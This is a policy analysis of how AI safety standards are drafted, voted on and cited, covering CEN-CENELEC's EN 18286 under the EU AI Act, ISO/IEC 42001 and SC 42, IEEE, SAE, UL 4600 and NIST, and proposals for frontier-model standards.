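National bodies and others submitted 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each, and the group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to consider requests to reconsider these answers. If the group had discussed every comment, it would have had less than two minutes for each, assuming eight-hour days. This resembles the Geneva meeting on Microsoft's document format, where delegates decided most issues without discussion, although JTC 21's members could choose which answers to reopen.

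The members then probably held a formal vote. The Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, ISS's *dnaSRPS EN 18286:2026* (2026), shows that the standard entered stage 50.20 on 14 May and stage 50.60 on 11 June. In the international coding system, these stages usually mark the opening and close of a final ballot, though 50.20 can also mean that a proof went to the secretariat. The October measures also suggest that there was a vote, since they removed it only after a positive enquiry. The entry gives no result, but the standard could hardly have gone ahead if the members had rejected it.

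CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. That was less than six months after the failed enquiry. ISO 45001 took almost two years to go from a failed ballot to publication.

The Commission has since cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal. It did so through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. Providers that follow EN 18286 can therefore claim a presumption of conformity with the Act's article on quality management more than a year before they have to comply with that article.

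One change between the draft and the published standard is visible from outside the committee. During the enquiry, ETUC described the draft as covering the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The published scope, given in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, covers only definition, implementation and maintenance. Dropping "improvement" may have relieved providers of a duty to keep improving their systems, or the committee may have moved that duty elsewhere in the text. This one-word change in the scope is not enough evidence to conclude that the standard was weakened.

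The quick recovery shows that the committee found enough changes to win over a broad opposition. Outsiders cannot tell who benefited from those changes, because they cannot see the comments or compare them with the answers.

### Who writes the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, investigated JTC 21's membership and complained that the work was "dominated by a few large companies". However, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the committee's own survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

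In March 2025, the inclusiveness group sent participants a questionnaire about their country, gender, experience, the time they spent on the work and the interests they represented. The response rate was good, with 146 of the 195 eligible people answering, but ETUC cautions that the sample may not be fully representative.

The 49 people who did not reply could change the result. The smallest possible majority from outside industry would be 74 of the 146 respondents. People from outside industry would then make up 38% of the whole committee if all 49 non-respondents worked for industry, and 63% if none did. The survey therefore supports the Commission's claim about those who answered, but it cannot show who has the majority on the whole committee.

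The term "independents" is also ambiguous, because a self-employed consultant may have an AI company as a main client and still feel independent. ANSI avoids this problem by classifying voters by sponsor, and IEEE suspected that members of its 802.20 group were hiding such ties. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for consultants on JTC 21 to disclose their clients. Without that information, the survey and the complaint could both be accurate, depending on how one classifies the consultants.

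A headcount also doesn't measure influence. Academics and officials could make up most of a group while a few companies supply most of the text, because their employees have more time. The Commission argues that translating the law into technical requirements takes industry expertise and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Both points are true and are good reasons for companies to take part, but they don't establish how much control companies should have.

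Some public-interest groups have a stronger position on JTC 21 than consumer advocates had on the American committees. The EU funds part of their standards work across all subjects, with grants averaging about €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. These groups told the Commission's evaluators that they still struggled with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

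National bodies, not the experts, make the final decision by voting on the drafts. Each is supposed to consult interested parties in its country first. National committees in which industry has more weight can still overrule a balanced working group, and the JTC 21 survey did not cover those committees.

### Confidentiality and the Ombudsman

The public cannot check the membership independently. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate in their work. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct also bars them from revealing other participants' identities or employers without their consent.

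Even the Commission has only partial information about JTC 21. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and some can use its online platform, which shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested the experts' affiliations and the minutes of the working group on risk management, the Commission replied in August 2025 that it did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

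The organisation had complained to the European Ombudsman in July. It relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. *James Elliott* held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and a 2024 ruling held that the public interest requires access to them. The organisation wanted the Commission to ensure that the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents were published, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

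The Commission gave three main answers. It said that the ruling on access does not extend to drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. Finally, it said that the rules for expert groups would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and that an AI provider's employees always have one.

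The last answer is right about excluding people but does not address disclosure. IEEE lets company employees vote but requires them to state their affiliations, and JTC 21 could adopt a similar rule without losing any expertise. The legal argument about drafts is stronger, since a draft has no legal effect and may never gain any. But if the public can see the documents only after citation, nobody outside the committee can use them to influence the text.

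The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had clarified its own role but was not satisfied about transparency. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally demand of the standards bodies.

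On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more of civil society. But she also made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) repeated that request in its headline.

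The Ombudsman oversees EU institutions, not private organisations, so her decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. Her suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC can keep their confidentiality rules unless the Commission persuades them to change them.

### The checks that remain

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard. The Court of Justice expects it to verify that a standard meets the requirements it is meant to cover. The Court also expects the Commission to subject the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring", as the European Ombudsman reminded the Commission when opening the inquiry.

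For the AI standards, the Commission's own staff will make this assessment, instead of the outside consultants it often uses. The staff will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be consistent with the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce.

These criteria suit some of the Act's duties better than others. A laboratory can repeat a test of a system's accuracy, but deciding whether a loss of privacy is acceptable takes judgement, and a committee that has to remove all discretion may end up requiring only a documented procedure. Under the checklist, requirements should also preferably cover the product rather than the company's resources or competence. This suits a standard for heaters better than one for quality management systems, which has to cover how the company works.

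The Commission has already used its power on the cybersecurity draft. In 2025 it reviewed a working version and identified improvements needed before the draft could become a harmonised standard, and the drafting team began a full rewrite. A refusal at that stage delays the standard by months. A refusal is much more disruptive once the standard is complete and companies are waiting for it, so the Commission may be tempted to accept a text it would have sent back earlier.

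The Commission can't correct a weak clause in a standard itself, because it has no power to interfere in the technical content. Article 41 of the Act lets it adopt common specifications instead, which are technical rules for cases where suitable standards are lacking. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it had no plans to write any, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

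The CPSC's rule on dressers put pressure on ASTM because the rule was ready and manufacturers disliked it. Common specifications would put similar pressure on JTC 21 only if members believed the Commission could produce them in time. As long as the Commission has no draft of its own, members who object to a demanding clause have less reason to fear the committee failing to agree on a standard.

Once the Commission has cited a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can make a formal objection that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. ANEC, ETUC or an injured person would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object for them. The Commission would also be reviewing its own earlier approval, although a formal complaint from a government would be hard to ignore.

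### The postponement

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and other support were available. Even without these, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement, would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. ETUC reported that the package was not expected to significantly affect the work in JTC 21.

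The proposal could well have affected the members' incentives. Without standards, a provider has to work out for itself how to comply with a general legal duty, so companies usually want the standards finished before the duty begins. Under the proposal, a provider that would rather not have the duty could gain from each month of delay until the final date, like the heater manufacturers who save money as long as the committee argues.

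The Council and the Parliament adopted the amending regulation in May 2026, citing the missing standards as one reason. Under it, the rules apply from the proposal's two final dates, whether or not the standards are ready. Slow work on a standard cannot postpone the rules by itself, though the first postponement may lead some companies to hope for another.

Providers need time to adapt once a standard exists. If CEN and CENELEC had delivered all the main standards by the end of 2026, as their boards intended, companies would have had at least 11 months to apply them before the first compliance date. By 21 October 2026, the two bodies had delivered only the standard on quality management.

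## AI standards at ISO/IEC, IEEE and SAE and in US policy

CEN and CENELEC had to write a new quality-management standard for the AI Act because the European Commission would not accept an existing one, ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, developed ISO/IEC 42001. Like most of the AI standards described below, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how organisations manage their work but leaves them to decide how safe an AI system has to be.

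### Who decides at SC 42

By September 2025, SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 observers, about 15% more countries than a year earlier, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). A third of the member and observer countries are developing countries. More than 800 experts take part, and about 250 people attend each plenary, half of them online.

Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since it began, and ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027. ANSI provides the secretariat. Irish experts lead two of the five main working groups, including the one on trustworthiness, and experts from the United States, Japan and China lead the other three.

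If all 75 countries voted on a draft international standard, 19 negative votes would block it. Seventeen would block it if they all came from P-members, because the other 32 would be just short of two-thirds of the P-members.

Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, IEEE and the AI benchmarking group MLCommons have liaison status, which lets them comment on drafts but not vote on them. The International Labour Organization was in the same position during the dispute over ISO 45001.

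The business plan lists the need to involve more consumer and societal interests as a resolved challenge, though it says the challenge may persist. As evidence of progress, it cites a project proposed by the OECD, an initial work plan that SC 42 agreed with the World Economic Forum, and more countries joining. This evidence is weak because the OECD represents governments and the World Economic Forum is financed largely by big companies.

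Outsiders can't easily see how SC 42 members vote. The committee keeps its working documents behind a login. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) states that resolutions passed unanimously unless otherwise noted, but members vote on drafts by correspondence.

### What SC 42 has been voting on

SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025 and was working on 61 more. The table lists some of those most relevant to safety, drawn mostly from the newsletters that ETUC helped produce in November and December 2025.

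| Subject | Document | Progress | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105 | Ballot on the draft international standard, November 2025 to February 2026 | Guidance |
| Logging of events | ISO/IEC 24970 | Ballot on the draft international standard, to February 2026 | Requirements and an information model |
| AI that nudges people's choices | ISO/IEC 25029 | Committee draft approved with comments in late 2025 | Guidelines and requirements |
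| Risks of generative AI | ISO/IEC TS 25568 | In development in late 2025 | Guidance |
| Testing generative AI | ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Under discussion in April 2026 | Methods for benchmarking and red teaming |
| Functional safety | ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | In development in late 2025 | Requirements |

Singapore proposed a standard on testing generative AI, and SC 42 discussed it at a plenary there in April 2026 (InDiplomacy, 2026). It covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*, the aim is to get results that others can reproduce and compare.

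A test method of this kind leaves open what result is good enough. Two laboratories could use it to count a chatbot's dangerous medical answers and both arrive at one in 1,000, but a buyer or regulator would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Agreeing on a method is useful progress, because nobody can enforce a limit without an agreed way to measure it. UL reached this stage with table saws when it published a test that no manufacturer had to pass.

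The functional safety project comes closer to a conventional safety standard. Functional safety concerns protective functions that must work when needed, such as a sensor that stops a robot when a person comes near. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the project began in 2020 with a technical report on using AI inside such functions and on using conventional safeguards to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. SC 42, JTC 21 and an IEC subcommittee planned to ballot the follow-up jointly.

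Part 1 of that follow-up contains requirements, but SC 42 chose to make it a Technical Specification, so the 25% limit on negative votes does not apply. A provisional document makes sense because engineers have little experience in showing that a neural network will behave safely, so the choice doesn't prove that anyone opposed Part 1. SC 42's roadmap mentions a possible upgrade to an International Standard in the second edition.

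Another project could shift costs between companies. According to a proposal on generative AI risks submitted on an ISO form, no standard defined the responsibilities of the companies involved, and holding a company responsible at a stage where it could not control the risk was inefficient. Model developers and the businesses that build products on their models may agree with that principle and still disagree about which risks each of them controls.

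### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020, and the standard came out in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. An organisation that follows it has to:

- adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
- assess and treat risks;
- assess how its systems may affect individuals and society;
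- audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

An annex lists controls, such as recording where data came from. The organisation may leave out a control if it explains why. A private auditor can then issue a certificate, and since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those auditors.

The standard doesn't set a level of safety. Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to establish its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Suppose one company allows its medical chatbot to give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, and a competitor allows one in 100,000. Both can conform if they follow the rest of the process.

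Members can agree on such a clause much more easily than on a number. A limit of one in 100,000 would force the first company to improve its product or withdraw it, so that company would have good reason to oppose the limit. The clause only requires the company to make and document a decision. Supporters of stricter rules still gain something, because an auditor can object if a company ignores its own criteria, and an injured customer's lawyer may later ask for those criteria. But someone who sees only the certificates can't tell the two companies apart.

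### Why it does not fit the AI Act

The European Commission found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had explained the problem in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief written soon after the Act's adoption. International AI standards tended to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

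The two definitions can lead to different decisions. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects 500 loan applicants a year, and the bank loses €100 in profit on each. The bank loses €50,000 a year, so a correction costing €200,000 a year would not pay for itself. But an applicant who loses the chance to buy a home may be seriously harmed, and the Act requires the software's provider to start from that harm.

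ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its AI systems' effects on individuals and to take the results into account when it assesses risk. SC 42 published separate guidance on these assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025. A bank could use the standard to protect its applicants, but it could also study a harm to them, decide to accept it and still conform. The Commission was therefore right not to grant a presumption of conformity based on the standard, though the standard may still be useful to a company that wants to organise its work.

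JRC also pointed out that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, because it gives a provider nothing definite to comply with. Some of SC 42's other work, such as its guidance on human oversight, therefore cannot support that presumption unless a European standard adds requirements.

CEN and CENELEC held a public enquiry on ISO/IEC 42001 from November 2025 to February 2026, aiming to adopt it as a European standard. ETUC explained that EN 18286 would still be the standard that covers the EU AI Act. A company may therefore use ISO/IEC 42001 for customers who want a certificate and EN 18286 for the authorities, though much of the paperwork should overlap.

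### Ethics, aircraft and driverless cars

*The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) describes IEEE's 7000 series as an attempt to turn ethical principles into engineering practices. Under IEEE 7000, published in 2021, a project team identifies the values of the people a system will affect, ranks those values and turns them into design requirements. Because each team decides on its own ranking, two teams could build quite different systems that both conform to the standard.

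IEEE 7001 defines testable levels of transparency, with separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators, but it doesn't require every system to reach a particular level. A hospital could still require one of these levels in a contract, which is easier than inventing its own definition of "transparent".

IEEE's usual rules on balance and approval apply to this series. IEEE prints the voters' names at the front of a standard but not how each voted, so readers can't tell from the published text whether anyone proposed a stricter clause and lost.

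Since 2019, SAE has worked with EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, on a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Engineers normally show that aircraft software is safe by tracing each piece of code to a requirement. They can't do this for a neural network's behaviour, because the network learns it from data. The standard therefore has to specify another kind of evidence, such as proof that the training data covered the conditions the aircraft will meet.

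The two organisations planned to limit the first edition to systems that stop learning before they enter service. An aircraft can't fly passengers without a regulator's approval, so a manufacturer that wanted a system to keep learning in flight would have to persuade the regulator without being able to rely on the standard. Leaving out the hardest case would weaken many product standards outside aviation, because manufacturers could sell whatever the standard didn't cover.

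Many of the individuals who vote on SAE's committee work for companies that will have to apply the document it produces. As at IEEE, the finished document will not show which members wanted stricter or weaker requirements.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. It requires the company to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes for the safety case to address, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate and no driving test that the vehicle must pass.

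These lists are similar to the catalogue of AI risks that JTC 21 set aside to finish its risk-management draft sooner. Judging by UL 4600, such a list can work without limiting which hazards a company considers, because the company also has to look for hazards the list omits. A UL panel with several interest categories approved the standard. Unlike the table saw proposal, UL 4600 did not require the manufacturers on the panel to add a particular device, and each company could argue for safety in its own way.

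### The federal government's role

The US government's main AI guidance, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and leads evaluations of American and foreign AI systems. According to NIST (2026), developers of the most advanced models have voluntary agreements to give CAISI access before release for tests related to national security. CAISI can use these agreements to get evidence that standards committees lack, though much of it may be too sensitive to share.

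NIST tries to speed up private standards-setting by writing "zero drafts". It prepares an initial text, invites public comment and offers the result to a standards body as a starting point. The first two cover AI testing and the documentation of datasets and models. A zero draft lets people who lack the time or money to join a committee comment early. The committee can still remove whatever it dislikes, and the people who commented may have no vote on those changes.

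In February 2026, NIST also started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI standards division, noted that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. A NIST paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do drew more than 600 emails. Many respondents wanted NIST to build on existing protocols instead of creating new ones.

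In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft that applies its existing voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI (Covington, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Schlenoff presents NIST as a neutral convener but also says the country needs standards that "reinforce US dominance in AI." These aims can conflict, because other countries' national bodies may be more suspicious of an American draft at SC 42 if its authors advertise it as a way to win. The NSA met similar suspicion when it proposed its ciphers to another JTC 1 subcommittee.

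### State laws that refer to AI standards

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the benchmarks for judging whether a company's risk management was reasonable. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so it is better evidence of how a state might use the standard than of companies' current duties. The Commission's objection would also apply here, because a company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 while setting its own limits on harm to others.

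California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework describing their approach to incorporating national and international standards. A developer may explain that it uses little of a given standard. Still, a new standard on frontier AI would immediately give the public something to compare these frameworks with.

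### Standards for the most capable models

A consensus standard could regulate the most capable models in at least three ways. It could set a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, above which a developer must add safeguards. It could also require particular evaluations, or forbid release until the developer meets certain conditions.

No consensus body appears to have voted on a requirement of this kind by mid-2026. The nearest project is a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI at INCITS, an ANSI-accredited developer of information technology standards. INCITS was still inviting participants in June 2026, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The framework is meant to cover the whole process of managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats.

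SC 42 has projects on generative AI in general. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26200* lists a proposal to evaluate large language models, and the vote on whether to start that work ended in December 2025. But the roadmap of one SC 42 working group puts a "potential AGI related topic" at least five years away. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

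If INCITS treats the framework as a safety standard, ANSI's criterion could limit AI developers to one-third of the votes. Otherwise, the criterion only keeps them below a majority. INCITS has good reason to treat the framework as a safety standard, because the announcement describes the risks as threats to public safety.

Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. He supports standardising now so that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, calls standards a bridge between innovation and public trust. The forum's members have a commercial interest in a standard that resembles what they already do, but they also know the most about testing frontier models. A standard could also bring less careful competitors up to their level.

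Others want more government involvement. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for giving government AI safety institutes a central role in several parallel efforts, to keep them consistent. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, compares AI companies to carmakers and banks and calls for federal safety standards and independent assessments. His proposal would not depend on a vote that includes the companies.

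The opposing argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good requirements. Hadrien Pouget, a policy researcher, warned in the online magazine Lawfare in January 2023 that the EU was relying on AI standards that did not exist. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued a year later in *We Need a Science of Evals* that evaluations needed more rigorous methods before people could have much confidence in them. This supports caution about making a test score binding, though Apollo was not arguing against standards.

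Suppose a standard requires extra security for any model that completes at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A model that completes 48 would be exempt, although chance could move its score by up to ten points in either direction. Better tools or more time might raise the score to 60, so a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could test the model less thoroughly.

A standard can also become outdated quickly. Schlenoff calls governance approaches designed for older, predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents. SC 42 took roughly three years to develop ISO/IEC 42001, long enough for several generations of models to appear.

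According to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), speakers at an ANSI conference in July 2026 discussed partial answers to these problems. One was to use capability thresholds and threat modelling in place of accident data that does not yet exist. Another was to write requirements general enough to last. The first idea has merit, because regulators can't wait until they have counted AI-assisted attacks, as the CPSC counted table saw injuries. The second has the same risk as ISO/IEC 42001, whose general wording lets each company choose its own limit.

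The doubts about the science are a stronger reason to reject fixed pass marks than to reject a requirement to test for specified dangers before release, give the model realistic tools and time, and disclose the method and results to an independent assessor. A committee could adopt that requirement while experts still disagree about pass marks, and the test results would provide better evidence for setting them in the next edition.
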